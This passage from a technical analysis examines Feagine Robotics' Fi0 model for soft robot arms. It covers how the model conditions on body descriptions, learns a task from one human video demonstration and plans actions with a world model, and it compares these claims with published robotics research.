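Feagine Robotics similarly writes that the state of a soft body becomes part of the state of the world. The graph's connections can stay the same, but Fi0 has to update the state entries, and the Body Tokens that depend on them, throughout the task.

How often Fi0 must update depends on the speed of the arm. The policy of Fan and colleagues plans 31 steps ahead and carries out eight before it takes new observations. Their training recordings have about 15 steps per second, so the arm would move for roughly half a second on old information. In that time, the tip of an A03 at top speed would travel about 60 cm, which is more than the arm's length. At that speed, Fi0 would need either much more frequent updates or a fast lower-level controller that corrects the arm's shape between updates.

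Shape alone may not be enough either. An arm can bend into the same curve because it is holding something heavy or because it is resting against the edge of a box. Pulling upwards would lift the load in the first case and move the arm away from the box in the second. To tell these apart, Fi0 would need measurements of force or cable tension, or a memory of what happened a moment earlier. Feagine has not said whether Fi0 has any of these.

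### Paths in June, actions in August

The design that 钛媒体 reported in June uses a shared action space, in which the model outputs a path for the tip. To connect a new robot, engineers would have to deal only with its controller, without changing the core of the model. Shunwei Capital praised this separation of path and hardware in the same article, so the reporter is unlikely to have misunderstood the design.

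In its August account, Feagine instead writes that Fi0 doesn't require "a unified geometric action space that all robots use", and that the model forms different control sequences according to each robot's reach, degrees of freedom, actuators and dynamics. A path for the tip is such a geometric action space.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a model can receive a description of the body and still output a path. In ACE-Ego-0, for example, Li and colleagues encode a graph of the robot's structure as a single token and supply it only to the part of the model that produces actions. The output is 22 numbers in the same format for every robot, with 11 for each of two arms: three for position, six for orientation, one for the gripper and one that marks whether the arm is in use. A separate controller on each robot carries out the result.

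Such a path has the same format on any hardware, but its content can depend on the body. A model of this kind could learn to give an A01 only points its arm can reach, which would remove much of the difficulty with shared paths. If Fi0 worked like this, 钛媒体 would be right about the controllers, and Feagine could still truthfully say that the model suits its actions to the body.

Two details count against this reading. In ACE-Ego-0, the number of outputs stays the same when the body changes, whereas the August release lists the dimensionality of the action among the things that must change. Feagine's remark about a unified action space also sounds like a deliberate rejection of the June design. It seems more likely that Feagine changed its plan, or at least its emphasis, than that it described one system in two ways. Feagine could settle the question by publishing how many numbers Fi0 outputs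 for an A01 and for an A03.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to add a robot. In the June design, the controller has to deal with friction and slack, and Peng's published work is mostly about such problems. If the model commands the actuators directly, it has to learn their quirks from data, and those quirks may differ from one arm to the next. For a small company, the safer design looks like a path that takes account of the body and a good controller to follow it.

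Removing the body token from ACE-Ego-0 lowered its success rate only slightly, from 72.8 to 70.9 percent, on a simulated benchmark of 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid. With 50 attempts per task, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The humanoid was also in the training data, so the result gives little indication of how much a body description helps with an unfamiliar robot.

### Do more bodies help?

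Researchers have studied body-conditioned policies for years, mostly on simulated walking creatures. NerveNet (2018) applied message passing to a graph of body parts, and its policy could transfer from a centipede with a few legs to one with more. MetaMorph (2022) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on about 100 simulated bodies. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* says such graph and Transformer policies can handle more complex bodies, but notes that most of them used simplified robots unsuitable for the real world.

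*Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) compared a newer policy, R-MoMo, with an older one, ModuMorph, after training each on 25, 50, 75 or 100 simulated robots. Both did better on unseen robots when they had trained on more. R-MoMo was consistently ahead from about 50 training robots onwards. On sloping ground it also gained more from each added robot, so the value of an extra body depends on the method as well as on the body.

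*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* describes a larger experiment. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots, split about evenly among humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. The robots varied in size, number of knees and joint limits. The researchers trained an expert policy for each robot, then trained a single policy to imitate the experts, using between 5 and 100 percent of the training robots. They tested this policy on the 20 percent of robots they had held back.

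Within a single class, training on all the robots instead of 5 percent of them could double the reward, the score for walking well. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids. To check whether more data could replace more bodies, the team kept only 5 percent of the bodies, about 40 robots, and increased the number of recordings from each. The score barely rose beyond four times the original data.

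The final policy also controlled the walking of two real robots that were not in the training set, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and, less well, a humanoid Unitree H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees, the robot settled into a stable limp. The study only covered walking on fairly flat ground. All the robots in each class had the same type of actuator, so the study can't show whether a policy would transfer from robots with motors at the joints to robots driven by cables.

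*OmniAct* (November 2026) extends the question to robot arms that handle objects. Fan and colleagues describe it as trained on a million bodies, though their dataset has 800,196 by their own count. They generated arms at random and discarded those that collided with themselves or couldn't reach typical grasps, which left about 0.4 percent of the candidates. A planner then recorded successful attempts at picking, placing, opening and closing in simulation. On 2,000 test episodes with unseen arms in unseen scenes, the policy succeeded 63.0 percent of the time. The results for reduced versions were:

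| Version | Success on unseen simulated arms |
|---|---|
| Full model | 63.0% |
| Half the bodies | 56.5% |
| One eighth of the bodies (about 100,000) | 36.2% |
| All bodies, but no graph of the robot | 57.9% |

The drop at 100,000 bodies is surprising because some classes in the walking study needed only about 100. Handling objects with many kinds of arm may be harder. But Fan and colleagues have only about 1.3 recordings per body, so when they removed bodies they also removed recordings. Some of the drop probably comes from having less data, but their experiment can't show how much.

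Removing the graph cost only 5.1 points, since camera images and the robot's own readings already reveal a good deal about its body. On real arms, the graph appeared to matter much more. The researchers tested the policy on a Franka, which resembles many of the simulated arms, and on the OpenYAM, which is at the edge of the training range. They gave each model 20 attempts per arm at moving an object to a target:

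| Model | Trained on these arms? | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | No | 14 | 13 |
| UMI with all camera views | No | 11 | 0 |
| MolmoAct2, a separate version for each arm | Yes | 14 | 7 |

The UMI version, based on a method for learning gripper movements, had the same training data as OmniAct but no graph. On the OpenYAM, OmniAct succeeded 13 times and the UMI version never did. That gap is too large to be luck, though it comes from one arm and one kind of task. It suggests that describing the body helps most when the body is unusual.

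The policy also changed how it approached objects to suit the arm. When an object lay at the limit of the short Lite6 arm's reach, the gripper came in from the side, about 20° above the table. The OpenYAM could easily reach the same distance, and its gripper came down from above. Feagine promises this sort of adjustment between an A01 and an A03.

*Cloak* (2026) complicates the case for training on more bodies. It trains a model with a single gripper and hides the gripper in the camera images, so that a new one doesn't look unfamiliar. The model scored 88.0 for task progress with the original gripper, and between 81.8 and 86.3 on three new bodies, including a robotic hand and a different arm. The score of a model without the masking fell from 89.3 to 54.4 on the hand. So one training body can be enough when the new robot differs mainly in appearance and can make much the same movements as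 the old one. An A01 and an A03 differ too much in what they can do for this approach to be enough.

### What three arms can teach

Feagine Robotics describes its three arms as "controlled embodiment variations" and argues that each additional length or segment count gives the model one more sample. Three is very few compared with the walking study, where even the smallest training sets had 13 or 14 robots of a single class. The arms also vary in an unhelpful way.

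A controlled comparison changes one property and keeps the others the same, but several properties change together from the A01 to the A03. The number of segments goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the length goes from 12 to 30 to 50 cm (a correlation above 0.999), and payload also rises. A model trained only on these arms can't separate the effect of an extra segment from that of extra length, so it might handle a two-segment arm of 28 cm but fail on a two-segment arm of 60 cm.

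Feagine has ways to improve on this. 钛媒体 reported that the company can make arms to order from 10 cm to 2 m long with the same drive and control architecture, so a long arm with one segment and a short one with three should be feasible. Feagine also uses two-arm and multi-arm systems in its research. These add new ways to divide a task, but they may consist of the same few arms. Simulation could supply many more bodies at little cost, as it did for the walking robots and for OmniAct, provided the simulated cables behave enough like real ones.

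The company also argues that a soft arm offers many body configurations because its shape varies continuously. Bending the A03 does change its reach and contact, but its cables, stiffness and motors are the same in every pose. Data from a thousand poses of one arm is therefore closer to more data on one body than to data on a thousand bodies. In the walking study, extra data of that kind soon stopped helping.

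However, Fi0 may not have to learn everything about a new arm from examples. The constant-curvature formulas give the approximate position of the tip for any length and number of segments. If Feagine builds them into the graph, much as Fan and colleagues calculate joint positions for rigid arms, the model only has to learn how real arms differ from the formulas and how to use their reach. That would reduce the number of bodies it needs to train on, though nobody has measured by how much for soft arms. OmniAct is little help in estimating this, because its arms have rigid links and most reach between 0.86 and 1.74 m.

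Because there are only three designs, the arms are probably more useful for testing a model than for training one. Feagine could train Fi0 on a wide range of simulated soft arms, excluding any with dimensions close to the A02's, and then run it on a real A02.

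## How Fi0 is meant to learn a task from one human demonstration

Testing Fi0 on an unfamiliar arm would show whether its existing skills carry over to a new body, but not whether it can learn a new task from one recording of a person.

### Retraining or a recording

Engineers usually teach a robot a new task by collecting demonstrations on that robot, fine-tuning its model on them and loading the new version onto the robot. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed this on a two-armed robot. Collecting 50 demonstrations of a task and fine-tuning on them took 4.0 to 4.9 hours. Fine-tuning also damaged older skills. Three models that each learned a new task this way kept only 20, 22 and 43 percent of their earlier performance on seven familiar tasks.

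In Feagine's version, as 网易 describes it, a person puts on the company's Ego headband and does the task once. The recording then becomes part of the model's input. If θ stands for the model's parameters and d for the demonstration, the two routes are

- fine-tuning: a = f(o, g, b; θ′), where training on new data has changed θ to θ′
- in-context learning: a = f(o, g, b, d; θ), where θ stays as it was

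The term "in-context learning" comes from language models, which can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots*, that where a robot stores a skill affects how long the skill lasts. After fine-tuning, the skill stays in the parameters until later training overwrites it, but with in-context learning the robot can do the task only while it has the recording. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a library of videos, and their robot retrieves one when the instruction and the scene resemble those of an earlier task. Feagine says several kinds of robot can share one demonstration, but the release does not describe such a library.

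Fine-tuning is also getting quicker, which weakens the case for avoiding it. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports 59 percent success on ten short tasks when the model had one demonstration in its input. After ten gradient steps (small adjustments of the parameters) on five minutes of data per task, success rose to 83 percent. A few minutes of data and a very short training run might suit many customers better than no training at all. Feagine Robotics argues that frequent updates are hard to sustain for models that run on the robot's own computer. This is a reasonable objection for robots in the field, but a weaker one for a laboratory robot with a server nearby.

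### What the Skill Encoder keeps

A one-minute recording at 30 frames per second has 1,800 images, most of them nearly identical. The Skill Encoder turns the recording into a set of skill tokens. According to the release, these describe

- which objects matter and what changes about them
- the stages of the task
- when the important contacts happen
- what the end state looks like

The encoder is supposed to leave out the path of the hand, which the release calls "just how that skill looks on a human body".

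Feagine has not published the encoder's design, the number of tokens or an example of one. In most models of this kind, a token is a list of unlabeled numbers, and training determines what they represent, so an engineer cannot simply delete the hand's path. The list above is therefore best read as a goal for the training. An outsider with access to the tokens could check it by training a small network to reconstruct the hand's path from them. If the network succeeded, the tokens would still contain the path.

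Feagine mentions opening a drawer as a goal that different robots can share. This example gives an idea of what should carry over. The details below are an illustration.

| In the recording | On a soft arm |
|---|---|
| The drawer and its handle are the objects that matter | The same |
| The hand reaches, takes hold, pulls and lets go | The same order, perhaps with extra steps |
| The hand holds the handle until the drawer is open | Contact is still necessary, but a hook may do |
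| The drawer ends 20 cm further out | The same |
| Four fingers curl around the handle | Depends on the gripper |
| The elbow bends and the hand moves straight back | Needs a different movement |
| The person pulls with a certain force | Not visible in the recording |

Pulling a drawer open is difficult for a soft arm, because it has no elbow and cannot shorten. To pull its tip straight back, it has to bulge sideways. Suppose the A03 has three equal segments and starts straight, with its gripper on the handle. If the first segment bends by θ, the second by 2θ the other way and the third by θ in the original direction, the tip stays on the original line and still points at the drawer. Its distance from the base is then 50 × (sin θ)/θ cm. The middle segment of Peng's prototype could bend by 120°, which makes θ 60° and the distance about 41 cm, so the drawer has opened by only about 9 cm.

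To open it fully, the A03 could let its gripper tilt, take hold a second time or use a moving base. An A01 cannot pull straight back at all unless its base moves. As with the cube and the bowl, some bodies need steps that the demonstration does not contain.

### When the path is the task

Leaving out the hand's path matters little with a drawer, because the runners let it move only one way. The path matters more in wiping, because the cloth has to pass over the whole surface and may end up where it started. A faintly stained table also looks much the same before and after wiping. In pouring, the end state is water in the cup, but whether the water gets there depends on the position of the spout and how fast the jug tilts.

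In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) used drawing, an extreme case, to measure how much a full demonstration adds. They trained a policy on 2,000 simulated drawings and tested it on 50 new ones. With a step-by-step demonstration as input, its error was 80.7 percent lower than that of a policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing. On a real arm, the reduction for unseen drawings was 47.9 percent. The picture contains every line but doesn't show how the lines were drawn. The results also got worse when the researchers removed the actions from the demonstration or kept less than one image per second.

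Those demonstrations were in the robot's own format, with actions included. In *Entangle*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used videos of people instead. They tested a two-armed Astribot S1 on six tasks that were not in its training, with ten trials each, and scored both the result and the procedure from 0 to 100. In training, each human video matched a robot recording moment by moment. For comparison, they trained a second version with human videos that showed a different run of the same task.

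| Task | Videos match moment by moment | Videos match only by task |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging blocks | 92 | 76 |
| Sweeping with a cup | 84 | 66 |
| Putting objects in unusual places | 91 | 35 |
| Passing an obstacle by a given route | 62 | 38 |
| Using a computer mouse | 96 | 26 |
| Wringing a towel | 76 | 7 |
| Average | 83.5 | 41.3 |

The second version could still learn which task a video showed, but its training did not require it to learn the details of the movement. It did fairly well with blocks and sweeping but failed almost completely at wringing a towel. The drop in performance for unusual places is more surprising, since that task depends on the destination and hardly at all on the path. A model that has learned to follow videos only loosely may default to the usual destination.

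Feagine can reasonably reply that the path of a tool is different from the path of a hand. If a person wipes a table in a zigzag, an A03 could move a cloth along the same path while its body bends into shapes no human arm can make. "What changes about the objects" could include such paths in detail, and then leaving out the hand would do little harm. If the tokens contain only stages and an end state, Fi0 will probably be poor at wiping and worse at pouring. The release is compatible with both possibilities.

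Copying a movement closely can also be a mistake. When Xiang and colleagues had their robot wipe the back of a picture frame, it held the frame steady as the person in the video had, but it also copied how the person withdrew their arms and caught the frame on a gripper. A version trained to follow the video less strictly let go of the frame too early. One recording doesn't show which details are essential to the task and which are accidents of the human body, so the model has to have learned the difference from other tasks.

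### One event, two cameras

Feagine's headband films the task from above the person's hands. A robot's camera may be near its gripper, and the two cameras produce very different images of the same event. An object's width in an image, in pixels, is roughly F × w/Z, where w is its actual width, Z is its distance from the camera and F is a constant of the camera. If F is 500 for both cameras, a 4 cm cube is about 33 pixels wide when the headband is 60 cm away and 200 pixels wide when the gripper camera is 10 cm away.

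The movement also differs. When a person lifts the cube, the head camera records the cube rising from a still table, while a camera on the gripper records a still cube and a table moving away. Software that detects lifting by looking for a moving cube would miss the lift in the gripper video. On a soft arm, the view also turns as the arm bends, and friction and sagging make the camera's exact angle uncertain.

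The Cross-view World Encoder is meant to give both videos similar internal descriptions, covering object positions, contacts, the stage of the task and what is likely to happen next. The release names two techniques for this, cross-view prediction and representation alignment, but gives no equations. The explanation below covers a typical form of each and may not match Feagine's method.

Suppose there are several pairs of images, each showing the same moment from a person's view and a robot's view. An encoder turns pair number i into two lists of numbers, hᵢ for the human view and rᵢ for the robot view. For prediction, training reduces

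L = ‖P(hᵢ) − rᵢ‖²

where P is a small network that estimates the robot's list from the human's, and the double bars stand for the distance between the estimate and the true list. On its own, this loss has a flaw. An encoder that gives every image the same list makes it zero without learning anything.

Alignment can prevent this with a contrastive loss:

L = −log [ exp(s(hᵢ, rᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(hᵢ, rⱼ)/τ) ]

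Here s measures how similar two lists are, τ (the "temperature") sets how strongly differences in similarity count, and the sum runs over all the robot images in the batch, including the correct one. The fraction is the correct image's share of the total. For example, if the correct robot image has a similarity of 0.9 to the human image, two other robot images have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, and τ = 0.2, the fraction is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be a third and the loss 1.10. Training lowers the loss by making the lists for matching views more similar than the lists for views that don't match.

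The choice of the other images affects what the encoder has to learn. It can find the match by the colour of the worktop if the others come from different kitchens, but if they come from the same recording half a second earlier, it has to represent whether the gripper has touched the cube. Xiang and colleagues apply the same formula to actions, comparing each action sequence only with others from the same task so that recognizing the task is not enough to find the match.

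### Evidence that linking views helps

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that prediction helps. A version of their model that went straight from the human video to actions succeeded on 34 percent of attempts at new tasks. Success rose to 43 percent when the model first estimated how far the robot had got in the task, to 55 percent when it also predicted what the robot's cameras (one on each wrist and a fixed one overlooking the workspace) would record next, and to 62 percent when it derived the actions from those predicted images.

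People and robots also work at different speeds, so two recordings can show different stages of a task at the same second. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to match the recordings by progress through the task. On a scale where the whole task is 1, the average error was 0.079 when matching by time and 0.006 when matching by progress. Matching by progress would be useful for a soft arm, which may need to pause to grip the drawer again.

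*Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Feagine's idea of separating a task from the body that performs it. Its predictor takes the robot's current view and two images from the demonstration, and estimates the internal description of the view the robot should have next. Training reduces the squared distance between this estimate and the true description, much as in the first formula above. The robot then searches for actions that lead to that view, and moves on to the next part of the demonstration only when it is close enough. In real-world tests, a UR5e jointed arm gave the demonstrations for a Franka, another jointed arm. That is a much smaller change of body than from a hand to a soft arm.

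Other results suggest that matching viewpoints make the problem easier. Xiang and colleagues filmed people from the position of the robot's head camera, and their model marks each patch of an image with its position in the frame. The model succeeded on 69.5 percent of attempts at seven simulated tasks when human and robot images shared these position marks, and on 48.8 percent when each kind of image had its own. Sharing the marks helps because the cube is in about the same part of both images, which wouldn't be true of images from a headband camera and a camera on the tip of an A03.

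Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-WAM*, took the opposite approach and deliberately varied the viewpoint. In a large part of their training data, they balanced first-person and third-person videos and changed the background, the objects and their positions. Their model did reasonably well on new tasks, but they did not test how much the mix of viewpoints contributed. An experiment that varied only the camera position would be more informative about Feagine's encoder than any of these.

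### How well one demonstration works

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) makes the largest claim for using a human video as a prompt. It describes a model that carries out unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes. For one of these, potting a plant, the robot began work 11 minutes after the person started recording. The table compares S1 with other systems that receive one video of human hands.

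| Source | New tasks | Success with the video | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Real robot, 20 trials per task | 62% | 19% for the best earlier method with the same video |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 in simulation, 300 attempts each | 47.0% | 17.5% for a rival model with written instructions |
| Xiang and colleagues | The same 7 | 69.5% | 46.2% for a version trained without human videos |
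| Skild AI | The company's own set | 66% of steps | 9% of steps with written instructions |

The rows are not directly comparable. Skild counted individual steps, and a person stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the rest. Both simulated tests used AI-generated videos of human hands. Still, all four results are in the same direction. Chen and colleagues' model also did slightly better than the best rival fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task, which reached 56 percent. Prompting compared less favorably in Skild's test, where a model fine-tuned on 2,000 demonstrations reached 86 percent.

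Zero-WAM's advantage comes partly from its larger and more varied training. In a fairer test, Zhou and colleagues started from the same video model and used only data from the 43 training tasks. The success rate was 11.0 percent with written instructions and 36.4 percent with human videos.

The benefit of a human video varies by task, which an average doesn't show. For putting bread in a basket, Xiang and colleagues got a success rate of 92.7 percent without a video and 90.3 percent with one, presumably because there is little else to do with bread and a basket. For stacking three blocks, the rate was 2.3 percent without a video and 70.3 percent with one. A demonstration helps when the scene alone doesn't make the task clear. Such tasks would be a better test of Fi0, because success with the cube and the bowl could come from guessing.

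On real robots the gains have been smaller in some tests. Zhou and colleagues gave their model 30 trials on each of three kinds of task, after training it on similar ones:

- placing an object in a container: 53.3 percent, against 43.3 for the rival with written instructions
- moving three objects in a given order: 33.3 against 10.0
- inserting two table legs: 16.7 against 0

The first difference is three trials out of 30 and could easily be chance. General-purpose AI models can use human videos too. In a 2026 paper, *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot that had to pick up a towel and a notebook. It succeeded in two of three attempts with each object when given a human video and in none without one, though three attempts are too few to conclude much.

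Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *The Imitator Game*, where they tested nine existing models on five tasks absent from training. In simulation, none succeeded more than 13 percent of the time without further training. On real robots, where people judged success, the best of four models succeeded 29 percent of the time. These models had trained on at most 45 tasks, and the researchers had adapted most of the models from other uses.

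The small number of tasks is a likely cause. Patel and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, training on a few demonstrations of each of many drawings worked better than training on many demonstrations of only a few drawings. They also trained a policy on three ways of folding a sweater. It folded correctly in 74 of 75 attempts with written instructions, but in only 59 with demonstrations. In several of the failures, it competently made the wrong fold. Skild similarly found that, on familiar tasks, written instructions worked better than videos after 1,000 hours of training data, but videos worked better with more data. Fi0's ability to learn from a demonstration probably depends more on the number of different tasks in its training than on the design of the Skill Encoder, and Feagine has not given that number.

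### What one video leaves out

Video does not record force, so a person wiping a table with 2 newtons looks almost the same as one pressing with 10, though the lighter touch may leave the stain and the heavier one may scratch the surface. Copying the path does not solve this on a soft arm, because the force also depends on the arm's stiffness. If the controller aims for a point 1 cm below the tabletop, an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 2 newtons, and one with a stiffness of 1,000 presses with 10 (both stiffness values are assumed). Chen and colleagues list missing contact forces among the limits of their method and suggest recording them with tactile gloves. The release does not describe any way of recording contact forces with the headband.

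In video filmed from above, the back of the hand can also cover the moment when a plug enters its socket or a thumb releases a catch. GPT-6 Astra failed in all three attempts to remove and reinsert a plug when it had only a video of a robot doing so. It succeeded twice when it also had the robot's recorded actions. A recording of bare hands never includes robot actions, so Feagine has chosen the harder kind of demonstration. Generalist AI's 59 percent comes from prompts that include actions, recorded with handheld grippers or on the robot itself. The company says that demonstrations with bare hands work "in some cases" but gives no success rate for them.

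It is less clear whether a demonstration can teach a movement the model has never produced. Most tests of new tasks combine familiar movements in a new order, as Patel and colleagues say their own tabletop tasks do. Skild reports that S1 flipped a pancake and dug a hole in soil without training on either, which is the best evidence so far that entirely new movements are possible. Skild does not give separate success rates for these two tasks.

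Errors add up in long tasks. If a robot succeeds at each step 66 percent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes ten in a row less than 2 percent of the time. The real figure may be higher, because Skild's robots sometimes retry after a mistake and easy steps succeed more often than the average. But a success rate per step with human help is weak evidence of how often S1 finishes a ten-minute job alone. The length of the recording can also be a limit. GEN-1.5 can take in only 30 seconds of input, which has to include both the demonstration and the robot's current camera footage.

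The most worrying result for Feagine may come from Skild's test of what happens as the robot's scene becomes less like the demonstration. Moving the objects by up to 30 cm or swapping them for similar ones did little harm. Success fell significantly only when the layout forced the robot to do half of the actions with its other arm, which required a different plan from the one in the video. Chen and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues each tested a single robot with two jointed arms. Such a robot can do most tabletop tasks in roughly the way a person does, but an A01 opening a drawer from a moving base cannot work that way.

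## How Fi0 is meant to predict and choose actions

A demonstration can show that the cube belongs in the bowl, and the Body Tokens can describe the arm as an A03, but many movements fit both. Feagine wants Fi0 to try several of these movements inside the model before the arm makes one.

### The loop

Suppose an A03 is holding the cube, and a cup stands between it and the bowl. According to Feagine Robotics, Fi0 would choose a movement roughly as follows (the cup is an illustration):

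1. Fi0 generates a set of candidate actions. The arm's length, degrees of freedom, reach and current shape limit what it can propose. One candidate might carry the cube straight past the cup, and another might bend around it.
2. The World Dynamics Model (WDM) starts from the current state of the world and rolls each candidate forward over several time steps. It predicts where the objects will be, what will touch what, and how far the task will have progressed.
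3. MAWA scores each predicted future on progress, chance of success, physical risk and the model's own uncertainty.
4. Fi0 uses the scores to select the next action, and the arm carries it out.
5. The cameras and sensors record what happened, and the loop starts again from there.

The last step is an inference from Feagine's statement that prediction "directly enters the control loop". Feagine doesn't say how much of an action the arm completes before Fi0 plans again.

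Each prediction in step 2 can be written as

x(k+1) = W( x(k), a(k), b )

where x(0) is the observed state of the world, a(k) is the candidate's action at step k, b is the body and W is the WDM. The chain of predictions is called a rollout.

Choosing among imagined futures is an established idea. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes several systems that do it, including IRASim, which simulates candidate paths and selects the one with the highest predicted value. Feagine's version is unusual mainly because it includes soft arms.

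An A03 can often hold the cube at the same point while bent into different shapes, so Fi0 has to choose a shape as well as a destination. One shape may press the middle segment against the cup. Another may clear the cup but leave the arm so bent that it can't lower the cube afterwards. An A01 can take only one shape for each tip position, so the candidates can differ only in route and timing. The loop can therefore help most on the A03, where three interacting segments also make the results hardest to predict.

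### A scoring example

Feagine gives no formula for MAWA, so the rule and all the numbers here are invented. A simple rule would be

score = progress + success − w × risk − uncertainty

where w is the weight on risk.

| | Progress | Success | Risk | Uncertainty | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path past the cup | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.275 |
| Detour around the cup | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.175 |

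With full weight on risk, the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 0.25 it takes the direct path, and at 0.5 the two tie. The predictions are the same in every case, so the weights determine how cautious the robot is. A laboratory might reasonably want different weights from a family with small children, but Feagine has not published the weights or said whether a customer can change them.

Adding the scores also lets high progress offset danger. If the direct path scored 1.0 for progress and 0.9 for success, it would win by 1.3 to 1.1 even with full weight on risk, though the cup would be in as much danger as before. *WB-RSI* (2026) describes a planner for humanoids that avoids this. The planner first discards any candidate that leaves the permitted workspace or matches a known failure, then compares the predicted progress of the rest. Such fixed limits are easier to check than weights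 and seem better for a robot that works near people. MAWA may include such limits, but Feagine mentions only scores.

Other methods use uncertainty differently. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), the robot follows a plan for longer when the predicted futures of several candidates agree, and replans sooner when they don't. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) keeps several plans available and switches to the one whose predicted state best matches what the robot observes. Either method would suit a soft arm, because the arm's real shape often differs from the planned one.

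### Planning with a learned model on real robots

The best-known test comes from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm. The predictor takes a movement of the gripper and estimates the model's internal description of the next camera image, rather than generating the image itself.

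To choose a movement, the system samples 800 candidates and compares the description it predicts for each with the description of a photograph of the goal. It then samples new candidates around the best ones, and does this for ten rounds. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, and the system plans again. The researchers tried this in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that outputs actions directly, which they had fine-tuned on the same collection of recordings.

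| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For picking and placing, both systems also received photographs of two intermediate stages, which somebody has to supply. Octo dates from 2024, and a current policy would probably do better. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand and chose one that worked well. Since the test robots were Franka arms like the one in the training data, the experiment shows that planning can work in a new room but doesn't test whether it can work on a new body.

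*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, describes the closest published match to Fi0's loop. A single model proposes actions, predicts the camera images and robot state that would follow each one, and estimates how likely that state is to lead to success. The robot then carries out the action with the highest estimate. On two difficult tasks with a real two-armed robot, planning this way gave a 12.5 percent higher average completion rate than letting the same model act directly.

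That gain depended on data about failures. Demonstrations nearly always succeed, so a model trained only on them has little basis for predicting the result of a bad action. The researchers had the robot attempt tasks, recorded its successes and failures, and trained the model further on those recordings. MAWA would presumably need such data to estimate success and risk. Feagine says it wants to learn from failures and recoveries, but doesn't say how many it has recorded.

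Better predictions alone can raise a robot's success rate. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), five versions of a policy propose actions, a world model generates a video of each, and a separate network estimates the chance of success. On a two-armed ALOHA-2 robot, replacing only the world model with one trained to predict the effects of actions more accurately raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

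### The time it takes

If Fi0 considers 32 candidates of ten steps each, the WDM has to make 320 predictions. At an assumed 5 milliseconds per prediction, this takes 1.6 seconds in sequence. The steps of one candidate have to run in order, because each starts from the result of the last, but the candidates don't depend on one another. A computer that could run all 32 in parallel at full speed would need about 50 milliseconds.

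At top speed, the tip of an A03 travels about 1.9 m in 1.6 seconds and 6 cm in 50 milliseconds. The slower version would have to stop and wait before each decision, so Fi0 needs either parallel hardware or fewer predictions.

Published planning times vary widely. Assran and colleagues needed 16 seconds per action on one consumer graphics card, or 2 milliseconds for each of 8,000 candidates, all looking one step ahead. They also tested NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates video. It took four minutes to evaluate 800 candidates, or 300 milliseconds each, and one pick-and-place attempt would have lasted over an hour. At 300 milliseconds each, the 320 predictions in the example would take 96 seconds. Feagine says the WDM predicts object states, contacts and progress, which suggests its predictions are more compact than video. That would be the sensible choice, but Feagine has not published Fi0's planning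 times.

Fi0 may also need fewer than 32 candidates because it proposes actions with a trained model instead of searching at random. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a policy propose eight actions at a time in simulation and let a world model choose among them. Success on 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 percent. On a subset of the tasks, using more than 16 candidates didn't improve results further. With unfamiliar objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, since choosing doesn't help when all the proposals are bad. Fi0 would have the same problem on a new arm if its candidates were unsuitable for that arm.

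### How far ahead to look

The WDM feeds each prediction into the next, so errors grow over a rollout. For example, a 1 mm error that grows by 20 percent per step reaches about 6 mm after ten steps. Friction and hysteresis make a soft arm's next shape even harder to predict.

A short rollout avoids some of this error but may end too early to be useful. Alrasheed and colleagues looked five steps ahead in tasks that took 16 to 53 steps. They also replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors. Success still fell from 92 to 41 percent when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. Their score measured distance to the target, but a good path may first lead away from it, as when the arm carries the cube around the cup.

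They suggest two remedies, and Fi0 might have both. One is a score that measures progress instead of distance, and progress is among MAWA's criteria. The other is to set nearer targets. Success rose from 30 to 76 percent when the researchers used targets from five steps ahead in an expert's run of the same episode. Fi0's skill tokens are supposed to describe the stages of a task, so they might supply such targets. But a human demonstration is a much less exact guide than a recording of the same simulated robot in the same scene, so the gain would probably be smaller.

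### When the best score is wrong

Choosing the action with the highest score also tends to favor actions whose scores are too high. Suppose 32 candidates are equally good, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will then be about 0.2 too high on average, as large as the gap between the direct path and the detour when w = 1. A wider search gives the planner more chances to find an action that scores well only because of a model error.

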